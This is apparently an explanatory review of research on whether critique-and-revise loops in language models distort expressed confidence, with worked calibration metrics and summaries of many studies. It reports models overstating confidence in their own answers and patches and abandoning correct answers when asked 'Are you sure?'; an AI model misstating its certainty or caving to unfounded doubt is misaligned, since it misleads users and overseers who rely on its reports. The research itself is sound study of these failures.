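# Whether critique-and-revise loops erode calibrated expressions of uncertainty

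## Calibration, hedging and what a revision loop can change

A critique-and-revise loop drafts an answer, gets criticism of it and rewrites it in response, once or several times. Developers build such loops around language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to fix errors, remove harmful content or improve the writing. The critic can be the model that wrote the draft, a second model, a fact-checking tool or a person. Most research on these loops is about whether the final answer is better than the draft. But rewriting can also change the wording that indicates how much a reader should trust the answer, such as "probably" or "80% sure".

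Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and how often the claims made at that confidence are true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, rain falls on about seventy of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that attaches 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also class a model that hedges every response as a calibration failure, but by their own definition it may not be one, since a uniform hedge could match the model's average accuracy. Such a model lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence.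 A revision loop can damage discrimination and calibration independently.

### Three places where uncertainty shows

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the answer's probability, which researchers usually adjust for length because long answers would otherwise look improbable. Users rarely see these token probabilities. Researchers without access to them can ask the model the same question many times and see how much its answers agree.

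Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model produces when asked how sure it is. Models also express uncertainty through hedged wording, which ranges from "may", "suggests" and "it is likely that" to "I don't know". Readers and downstream programs usually have only the stated confidence and the wording to judge uncertainty by, and a rewrite can change both directly.

Hedges are the hardest of the three to turn into numbers. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define a sentence's uncertainty as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the sentence in context. "Maybe Bournemouth" is more uncertain than "Bournemouth" because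 it would leave a listener less convinced. To estimate this uncertainty, researchers assign values to particular phrases, fit a mapping on a small set of examples, or have a second language model grade each sentence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists all these methods and warns that, with any of them, the wording may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's actual uncertainty.

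A model's wording, its use of "I don't know" and its numerical confidence score can express different levels of certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested this with short stories about an object hidden in one of several boxes. Some stories ruled out all boxes but one, while others left two open. When two were open, the small model Qwen3-4B still expressed certainty in 14% of cases through its wording, in 27% when the prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply, and in 80% when the prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5. The 80% may be partly due to the set-up, because the model had to give the score without first writing an answer. But the three signals also responded differently when the researchers took the cases where the model had been wrongly certain and amplified threefold twenty internal features that drive words like "might".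 Nearly all the assertive sentences became tentative and 30 of 82 committed answers became "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 scores dropped below 5. An edit that makes a text sound more careful can therefore leave the model's numerical score unchanged.

Ji and colleagues found a similarly loose link between hedging and uncertainty in three other models of seven or eight billion parameters. They measured uncertainty by how much the meaning varied across repeated answers to the same question. For Llama 3.1, its correlation with hedging was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on a third. They also found a single direction in the network's internal activity that controls hedging. Adding it makes the answers more tentative, and subtracting it makes them more assertive.

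In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether each model uses hedges such as "perhaps" consistently, even if in its own way. For each hedge, they computed the average agreement among repeated answers when the model used it, then checked whether that value held for other questions. It was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average for new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 for a different dataset. The models ranked their hedges in a fairly stable order, but much of that order came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences with no hedge, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. In studies of revision, the complete loss of a hedge is therefore easier to interpret than a change from "possibly"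 to "probably".

### Measuring the match

This research repeatedly uses three scores, all calculated from only a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and whether the answer is right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

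The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

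Suppose a model gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 40 right, then gives 50 more at 0.6 and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.05. The squared differences between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) add up to 20.5, for a Brier score of 0.205. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 of them, and the two are tied in 1,000. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (800 + 500) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.62.

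Now a round of revision raises every confidence to 0.95 without changing any answers. Accuracy stays at 70%, but ECE rises to 0.25 and the Brier score to about 0.27. AUROC falls to 0.5 because every answer now has the same confidence, whether it is right or wrong. Two other revisions of the same 100 answers show why a single score is not enough.

| Confidence after revision (70 of 100 answers right throughout) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
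|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: 50 answers at 0.9, 50 at 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| All raised to 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.50 |
| All set to 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| All raised by 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.222 | 0.62 |

Setting every confidence to the overall accuracy produces a perfect ECE but removes all the draft's information about which answers were less certain. Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, even though the confidences move further from the actual accuracy. The Brier score gets worse in both cases, though only slightly in the first. ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers, so values from different studies are not strictly comparable.

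Better answers do not guarantee better calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) described networks whose miscalibration grew even as their classification error shrank. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in six language models tested before and after they were trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice exam questions, the training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error, computed from token probabilities, by 0.131. Putting the questions in chat format added another 0.027 to the error. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can worsen calibration further. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that it made Qwen3-8B more overconfident, raising the model's average confidence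 from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Not every draft starts out overconfident. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and kept 99 after checking the answer key. The confidence stated with each answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Claude. When a second request asked for the probability that the finished answer was correct, DeepSeek's estimates were too low, averaging 0.776 against an accuracy of 0.909. Rewording that second request, with the answers held fixed, changed the scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Each model made fewer than ten mistakes, so these figures are rough. Even so, if researchers word the confidence request differently before and after revision,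 the wording alone could shift the scores by several hundredths, which is enough to matter in the comparison.

### The loop, step by step

Critique-and-revise loops go back to two papers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model answer provocative requests, criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it. They repeated this four times for each request, drawing a principle at random from a set of 16, and then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used the loop without the training, only to improve the answer being written.

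In Self-Refine, a model drafts a response to a request, then receives the request and the draft with instructions for writing feedback. Madaan and colleagues wanted the feedback to identify a specific phrase and propose a specific change to it. To revise, the model receives the request and all earlier drafts and feedback, and writes a new version. The cycle ends when the feedback contains a stop signal or after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in their experiments. The researchers judged the results by task success and by the preferences of people and GPT-4, none of which measures calibration.

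Each step in the loop can change how uncertainty is expressed. The critic's instructions define what counts as a fault, and a critic told to find weak phrasing may well flag a hedge. The revision step produces a whole new text, so a qualification can disappear even if the critic never flagged it. The stopping rule determines how many times this can happen. Some models also revise almost regardless of need. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns in a word-association game, and its score went down. The other four models in the study improved on the same game.

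Self-critique is criticism that a model produces of its own output without new evidence. An external critic is any other source of criticism, and its most important feature is whether it provides information the writer lacked, such as a retrieved document, the result of running code, or a measurement. A second model with no sources of its own supplies another opinion, which is useful if its mistakes differ from the writer's. Agreement among a single model's answers is less useful. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each trivia question, and in four of the nine cases where DeepSeek had been wrong, all three repeated the mistake.

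The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks using feedback from a prompted model, but it found that self-correction worked well wherever reliable external feedback was available. Self-Refine fits that account. It produced large gains in tasks like dialogue but almost none in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an external source told the model its answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above five percentage points. The benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports steadier improvement from methods that consult external resources, although methods without them helped too.

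Results from newer models are more favourable to self-critique, at least where answers are easy to check. Stav and colleagues tested five models on logic puzzles that ask for a set of true and false values satisfying a formula. These puzzles are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. A second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average and spoiled at most 2.1% of answers. This affects what should count as evidence, because a model that verifies its solution has good reason to be more confident even though it has consulted nothing outside itself. Rereading an essay and finding it persuasive does not give a model that reason.

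How a loop presents the draft also affects how the model judges it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in a model's reasoning, then showed the same statement labelled as a user message, a tool output or a memory entry. Models explicitly rejected it far more often under these outside labels. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, the rate rose from 0% to 86.7% with the memory label, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, each with 30 trials. These rates count only explicit rejections; models often worked out the right answer silently and let the false step stand. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a matching effect on confidence in six models, which rated an answer 0.16 to 0.27 higher on average, depending on the method of asking, when it appeared as their own reply than when it came from the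 user. A loop that pastes the draft into a user message before asking for confidence could therefore lower the rating without adding any information about the answer.

### What counts as erosion

A loop erodes calibration if, across a set of claims, stated confidence matches the truth less well after revision than it did in the draft. A rewrite can also change the claims, so the comparison has to include their accuracy. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat stated confidence as a model's description of its own behaviour and would test it against the share of repeated attempts that are correct. They note that the judgments of correctness must come from outside the model. If a loop only brings a model's confidence into line with the model's own opinion of the answer, that does not show better calibration.

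The calibration of a single sentence cannot be checked against a frequency, so a change to its hedging has to be judged by whether it had grounds. Suppose a draft says that a drug "may reduce relapse", based on one small trial. Changing this to "reduces relapse" is an improvement if the critic finds two large trials with the same result, but a loss if the critic only objects that the sentence sounds weak. Likewise, adding "although many patients dropped out" is right if the trial report records this and ungrounded if nothing in the material does. A draft may also hedge something that its own sources establish beyond reasonable doubt, and removing that hedge improves the text without any new evidence.

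Counting hedges doesn't show whether an edit was justified. The count falls by one whether a hedge is removed because the critic found large trials supporting the claim or only to change the tone. It rises by one whether an added caveat is true or invented. A study has to examine the evidence behind each edit or check whether the revised claims are true.

Critics suspect that revision loops do three kinds of damage, each detectable in a different way. One is a form of certainty inflation in which the loop removes warranted hedges. Comparing the rewritten sentence with its source reveals the change, even though the answer may be as accurate as before.

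A loop can also replace uncertainty with a higher number, as in the worked example where every confidence became 0.95. Bai and colleagues had a similar problem in the part of their system that compares two answers. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to the range from 40% to 60%. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated self-correction lowers a model's uncertainty until it settles, without any outside information. It also credits this drop with making self-correction effective, so the drop doesn't prove harm by itself, but it becomes harmful when confidence rises faster than accuracy.

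The remaining kind of damage occurs when the writer confidently adopts a critic's error. Bai and colleagues noticed that their model's critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated complaints, though the revised answers were still generally less harmful. An exaggerated complaint does little harm when the aim is to remove offensive content, but accepting a false correction in a factual text introduces a false statement. Stav and colleagues recorded false flips, in which right answers became wrong, even without an outside critic. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%, so its accuracy barely changed. How far a writer should yield to a critic depends on how often each is right, and Bayes' rule can be used to work it out. Yielding too easily can worsen calibration. In the example of 100 answers above, if the model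 accepts false corrections to five of the 40 right answers it held at 0.9, and gives the wrong replacements the same confidence, ECE doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

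## Models that review their own answers and confidence

A model that criticises and revises its own answer receives no new text except what it writes itself. If its confidence then rises while its accuracy does not change, no outside evidence can justify the rise. Most experiments on such loops use exam or trivia questions with known answers, so researchers can compare confidence with accuracy after every round.

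### Repeated revision of exam answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran the loop on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They used two small open models: Llama-2-7B, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The loop has three steps:

a₀ = LLM(q)

fₜ = LLM(q, aₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = LLM(q, aₜ, fₜ)

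Here q is the question, aₜ is the answer after t revisions, and fₜ is the feedback on that answer. "LLM" is the same model in every line. In a second version, the model first wrote up to 128 or 512 tokens of reasoning, which was then included in the input at every step. In a third version, the researchers first trained the models on examples of self-correction. They measured confidence from token probabilities rather than from a number the model stated, and computed expected calibration error (ECE) over ten groups.

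With the plain loop, Llama-2's accuracy fell over the rounds and ended lower than with any other version. The DeepSeek-distilled model's accuracy dipped at first and then improved. Llama-2 was most accurate with 512 tokens of reasoning, but its accuracy in that setting also fell in the later rounds. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's 4,096-token context limit, so it is weak evidence about the effects of self-criticism.

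The abstract reports that expected calibration error (ECE) increased steadily, but the detailed results are less uniform. In Llama-2's first round, accuracy rose with confidence, apart from some overconfidence at the top of the scale, which had grown by the fifth round. Llama-2's ECE was lower when it wrote out its reasoning. The distilled model began with a much higher ECE than Llama-2 and stayed high throughout. Its most confident answers did become less accurate between the first and fifth rounds, but the description fits a model that was badly calibrated from the start better than one that steadily got worse with revision.

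The errors are also oddly large. Llama-2's ECE stayed below 0.7, and the distilled model's was higher than Llama-2's. When a model is overconfident in every group, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so an ECE of 0.7 requires an accuracy of 30% or less. Guessing among four options gives 25%. ECEs near 0.7 suggest that something besides ordinary overconfidence contributed to the scores, perhaps the way the researchers extracted answers or probabilities.

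### Calibrating before, during or after revision

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with temperature scaling. A language model gives each option a raw score, z, before turning the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a number τ first:

p(y) = exp(z_y ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z ÷ τ)

If two options score 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 0.88 when τ is 1 and 0.73 when τ is 2. A higher temperature therefore lowers confidence without changing which option comes first. In this study, a small additional network estimated the right temperature for each task. The researchers combined this step with revision in three orders:

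- calibrate the first answer, then revise it repeatedly;
- revise and calibrate in every round, aₜ₊₁ = Calibrate(Revise(aₜ));
- revise for T rounds, then calibrate once, a_final = Calibrate(a_T).

Calibrating once at the end gave a markedly lower ECE than either of the other two orders. With Llama-2, those orders left ECE well above its level after revision alone. The introduction, results and conclusion all favour a single calibration at the end, but the abstract wrongly describes calibration in every round as the most effective at reducing ECE.

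Huang and colleagues say this happens because revision shifts the model's confidence and so undoes an earlier correction. That explains why calibrating first fails, but not why calibrating in every round fails, since that procedure also ends with a calibration step. The distilled model's accuracy also rose steadily when the researchers calibrated first, which is unexpected because temperature scaling leaves the top option unchanged. Sampling answers at the new temperature could produce this rise, but the equations don't include sampling.

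Calibrating in every round can work in a related setting. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated the cycle five times. Accuracy and AUROC barely changed (57.3% to 56.7% and 0.711 to 0.704), but from a calibrated start, average confidence drifted to 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. The researchers then chose a new temperature each round so that the average spread of the model's probabilities matched that of the calibrated starting model. This method needs no answer key, yet in all but one of the variants they tried, it brought ECE to within 0.01 of the level achieved by recalibrating with one.

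Most of the drift came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a sampling rule that excludes unlikely tokens. Neither cause applies to revision by prompting, but studies of it can run into the same measurement problem. Before calibration, the model's average confidence was 0.963 and its accuracy was 57.3%. Confidence had little room to rise, so raw ECE changed by only 0.015 over the five cycles. An experiment that starts with a model close to certainty can miss further inflation, and any intervention that makes such a model less certain will look like an improvement.

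### Asking "Are you sure?"

An earlier experiment shows that ECE can rise even while a model loses confidence. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, gave GPT-3.5 the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target common misconceptions. They asked "Are you sure?" after each answer, collecting ten rounds of answers. The first repetition cut accuracy from about 70% to about 45%. Changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one made up about 32.5% of responses, and corrections made up 12.5%. ECE, again calculated from token probabilities, rose from 0.17 to 0.30.

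The gap between confidence and accuracy grew, which Krishna and colleagues describe as growing overconfidence. But GPT-3.5 was overconfident throughout, so adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough average confidence of about 0.87 before the question and 0.75 after it. On that estimate, the model became less confident, but its accuracy fell about twice as far as its confidence. The calibration error came mainly from the model abandoning correct answers.

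GPT-3.5 opened every reply to "Are you sure?" with an apology, whether or not it had made a mistake. In one example, it correctly answered that Canada is independent of the United Kingdom, then apologised and chose the option that Canada is part of the United Kingdom. Krishna and colleagues suspected that apologising made the model more likely to change its answer, so they tried two prompts that didn't imply doubt. Repeating the question reduced apologies to 44% of replies, and accuracy rose over the rounds from 69.1% to 74.2%. Asking the model for more relevant facts before it answered again eliminated apologies and raised accuracy from 68.7% to 73.7%. Neither prompt produced the jump in ECE. Since the prompt with 44% apologies did as well as the one with none, the apology probably matters less than the suggestion that the first answer was wrong.

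Later work on a smaller set of TruthfulQA questions also points to the wording. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, from SmolLM2-1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, by having them revise their earlier answers for up to five rounds. Few multiple-choice answers changed in either direction. Many more free-text answers did, with useful corrections in early rounds and a growing number of changes to wrong answers later. The evidence is indirect, because the study didn't measure confidence and its models differ from GPT-3.5. Still, the multiple-choice format clearly doesn't produce mass reversals by itself. Free-text revision may be the greater risk in practice, because the model can introduce new mistakes as well as choose among old ones.

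### A loop that improved calibration

*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* reports the opposite trend, a fall in expected calibration error (ECE). In one task, Zephyr-7B answered multiple-choice questions that test for social bias, and the researchers told it in every round to keep its answer unbiased and avoid stereotypes. For questions about physical appearance, sexuality, religion and disability, ECE fell and levelled off within the first or second round.

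The other task was to continue a text without toxic language. Here the researchers used rank-calibration error, which measures whether outputs with lower uncertainty are better on average. The error stabilized from about the sixth round. It depends on the order of the confidences, not their level, so a general rise in confidence would not change it. The choice of measure could therefore explain why the toxicity result looks better than Huang and colleagues' result. It can't explain the result on bias questions, where both studies calculated ECE from token probabilities.

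The task and instruction explain the different results better than a difference between the models, which is possible but less obvious because Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B are about the same size. An instruction to avoid stereotypes identifies the kind of mistake to look for, and the model's answers on the bias questions reached their best level after one revision. Neither "Are you sure?" nor general feedback on an exam answer identifies a kind of mistake.

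Better answers can lower ECE even if the model's confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) compared accuracy with ECE across five benchmarks and found a correlation of −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to −1 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a model reports high confidence on almost everything, its ECE mostly measures how often it is wrong. ECE may therefore have fallen on the bias questions because the model corrected its answers. Testing this would require the same model, measure and number of rounds on both kinds of question. The moral self-correction study left out reasoning tasks because researchers still disagree about whether self-correction works on them.

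### Criticising the confidence as well as the answer

In the loops above, the model criticised its answer, and its confidence changed as a side effect. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to improve the confidence itself. In each round, the model saw the question and all its earlier responses. The researchers prompted it to look for ambiguities, logical steps and overlooked points that could improve both its answer and the calibration of its confidence score, then give a new answer and confidence percentage. They tested Llama, Qwen and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 over five rounds on six benchmarks.

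Averaged over the models, ECE rose and AUROC fell on factual questions, including those that combine several facts. Mathematics showed only a slight improvement, and accuracy did not improve notably on any type of task. The averages combine opposite changes, since Qwen grew more confident over the rounds and Llama less confident, on the same questions and with the same instructions. The two distilled models changed less. Zong and colleagues conclude that repeated self-critique amplifies a tendency each model already has. If so, a loop's effect on certainty depends on the model, and even the direction of the change for Llama can't be predicted from a result for Qwen.

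Zong and colleagues also tested a form of training, described below, and compared it with self-critique. These are their results for Qwen-2.5-7B when it stated its confidence as a percentage:

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComparisonQA (single facts) | First answer | 69.7% | 0.195 | 0.628 |
| | Self-critique | 68.4% | 0.238 | 0.630 |
| | Trained on critiques | 70.0% | 0.194 | 0.630 |
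| StrategyQA (several facts combined) | First answer | 65.1% | 0.226 | 0.612 |
| | Self-critique | 62.9% | 0.238 | 0.603 |
| | Trained on critiques | 69.0% | 0.179 | 0.644 |
| MATH-Perturb (altered mathematics problems) | First answer | 37.8% | 0.609 | 0.571 |
| | Self-critique | 37.4% | 0.610 | 0.578 |
| | Trained on critiques | 40.0% | 0.588 | 0.593 |

On ComparisonQA, self-critique raised Qwen's ECE by 0.043 but lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. If Qwen was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen from roughly 0.89 to 0.92. AUROC hardly changed, which suggests that confidence rose on right and wrong answers alike. Critics of revision loops expect this pattern. It differs from GPT-3.5's response to "Are you sure?", where calibration worsened mainly because accuracy fell.

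The StrategyQA figures are less reliable. Qwen's three accuracies in this comparison match whole numbers of correct answers out of 229, so the test set was probably that small, and a change in ECE from 0.226 to 0.238 could easily be chance. Self-critique also didn't always improve calibration on mathematics. It raised the distilled Qwen model's ECE for stated confidence on MATH-Perturb from 0.480 to 0.516.

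### Training on critiques that know the answer

The better results in the table come from a critic with more information. Zong and colleagues collected the student model's answers and confidence scores on 2,000 training questions and gave them to GPT-4o, the teacher, together with the correct answers and reference material. GPT-4o wrote a critique of whether each score was too high or too low given the quality of the reasoning. The researchers then trained the student to produce such critiques from the question and its own answer and score.

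One training question was whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. The student expressed doubt but answered "no" with 50% confidence. GPT-4o, which had the reference answer of "yes", suggested about 20%, citing both the wrong conclusion and the student's uncertainty. Without the reference, a model reviewing the student's answer could detect the hesitant reasoning but couldn't check the conclusion against the correct answer. From 2,000 such cases, the student can learn which features of its reasoning tend to accompany mistakes, then use them on new questions that come without a reference.

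This also fits the difference between tasks, since training helped on questions that require several steps, which leave more reasoning to inspect, but changed almost nothing on ComparisonQA's single facts. Some of the gain comes just from information about which answers were right. Zong and colleagues trained Qwen, without written critiques, to state 80% confidence in answers it had got right and 20% in those it had got wrong. On StrategyQA, this lowered ECE from 0.226 to 0.193, about 70% of the improvement that critiques produced. On MATH-Perturb, this training didn't help, while critiques lowered ECE by 0.021.

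The learned skill also transferred. After training on StrategyQA critiques, Qwen had an ECE of 0.571 on MATH-Perturb, which is still very large but slightly better than after training on mathematics. Other training methods have done much better on their own test questions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Small models can evidently learn to state calibrated confidence, even though prompting them to reconsider their confidence doesn't reliably calibrate it.

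### Whose answer it appears to be

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the term "ownership bias" for the extra confidence that models place in answers shown as their own. Averaged over six open models, this bias reached 26 percentage points when the models chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". For Qwen3-30B, it reached 46 points. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, showed a smaller bias of 8 to 22 points, depending on how the researchers asked.

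Their fix, which requires no training, is to place the question and the finished answer in a user message and only then ask for confidence. On MMLU, it lowered the six models' average ECE by 0.098 when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", by 0.179 when they used percentages and by 0.261 when they used phrases. GPT-5.2's ECE fell by 0.077, 0.087 and 0.113 respectively. The fix also lowered average ECE on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and exam questions without answer options, though for some models the benefit was close to zero.

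The test's design partly explains the size of the improvement on MMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in each of the four options separately, and three of the four are wrong, so anything that makes a model less confident in every option will lower ECE. The models remained overconfident even after the repair. Since only one option can be right, their confidences in the four should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. The researchers didn't report AUROC, and their plots show no clear separation between right and wrong answers. The repair therefore reduces overconfidence in general, but there is little evidence that it helps a model identify its mistakes.

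Ownership bias led the models to give the user's answers less credit, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models defer too readily to users. It also puts self-critique at a disadvantage, because the draft in an ordinary chat appears as the model's own reply, and these models overrated answers most in that position. Attributing a bad argument to the model can also make it more persuasive. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models abandoned right answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when a wrong counterargument carried a note that the model had written it earlier.

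### Evidence from stronger models

The results on repeated revision come from old or small models. Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and Zephyr-7B date from 2023, and Qwen-2.5-7B from 2024. Current models are far more capable, and developers train many of them to reason at length before answering, which can include checking and revising their work. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that such models were consistently better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts, and attributed this to the models adjusting their confidence as they reason. Revision during reasoning might therefore improve calibration where a separate request to reconsider does not.

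But when a model lacks the relevant fact, longer reasoning can make it more confident in a guess. Mei and colleagues varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini could reason. On difficult science questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose considerably more. On questions that the models got wrong at every length, ECE rose between the shortest and longest settings by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

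Mei and colleagues then had a fresh copy of each model read the earlier reasoning and give a new confidence for the original answer. The copy could not change the answer, so false flips could not affect the result. A neutral request to reconsider slightly raised ECE on average and moved some answers into the highest confidence range. Asking the model to find flaws lowered average ECE on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on SimpleQA. But as with Qwen and Llama, the effect went in opposite directions for different models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled.

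The closest test on more recent systems is *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote patches for 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run tests, then estimated the probability that each patch worked. The study measures how well strong models judge finished work by copies of themselves, but it doesn't replicate the multi-round loops, because the models reviewed each patch only once and didn't revise it.

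The reviewers overestimated how often the patches would succeed. GPT's patches succeeded 35% of the time, but its reviewer gave them an average probability of 73%. The figures were 22% and 77% for Gemini, and 27% and 61% for Claude. Reviewers that saw only the task, before any patch existed, were slightly better at separating eventual successes from failures for all three models, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. Estimates requested during the work were also unreliable. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, almost regardless of whether the patch would succeed, and three quarters of the way through it averaged 17%, below the true success rate.

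The researchers also told reviewers to look for bugs before giving a probability. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another function would still leave the new field out of the results, and the patch failed. Overall, the new instruction lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

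To see whether reviewers had become more discerning or just gloomier, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in confidence on working patches with the drop on failing ones:

| Reviewer | Drop on working patches | Drop on failing patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
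| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT's reviewer lowered its confidence in good and bad patches almost equally. Its ECE fell because it was more pessimistic overall, which improves calibration whenever most patches fail. Applying a standard statistical correction to the ordinary reviewer's scores gave a much lower ECE of 0.01, without any search for bugs. Gemini and Claude lowered their confidence more on the patches that failed, as a useful critic should, but neither difference was statistically significant.

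## Rewriting and polishing hedged text

Paraphrasing experiments isolate the rewriting step of a revision loop, because they involve no critic and the model is not asked to change the content. A paraphrase that expresses more certainty than its source shows certainty inflation, because the model has added no evidence.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test, in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They took 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased every sentence. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times journalist would and simplified the language of the X-ray sentences. None of the prompts mentioned certainty.

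### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define the change in certainty as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

where c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. Their distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero, and they count increases and decreases separately.

They never calculate c itself. Earlier classifiers, which score one sentence at a time, are poor at detecting small increases in certainty. One gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 when the sentence said they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues instead showed GPT-5.4 mini both texts, without revealing which was the original, and asked which presented its main finding more confidently. The model chose from five options, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second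 time, and they counted contradictory verdicts as no difference.

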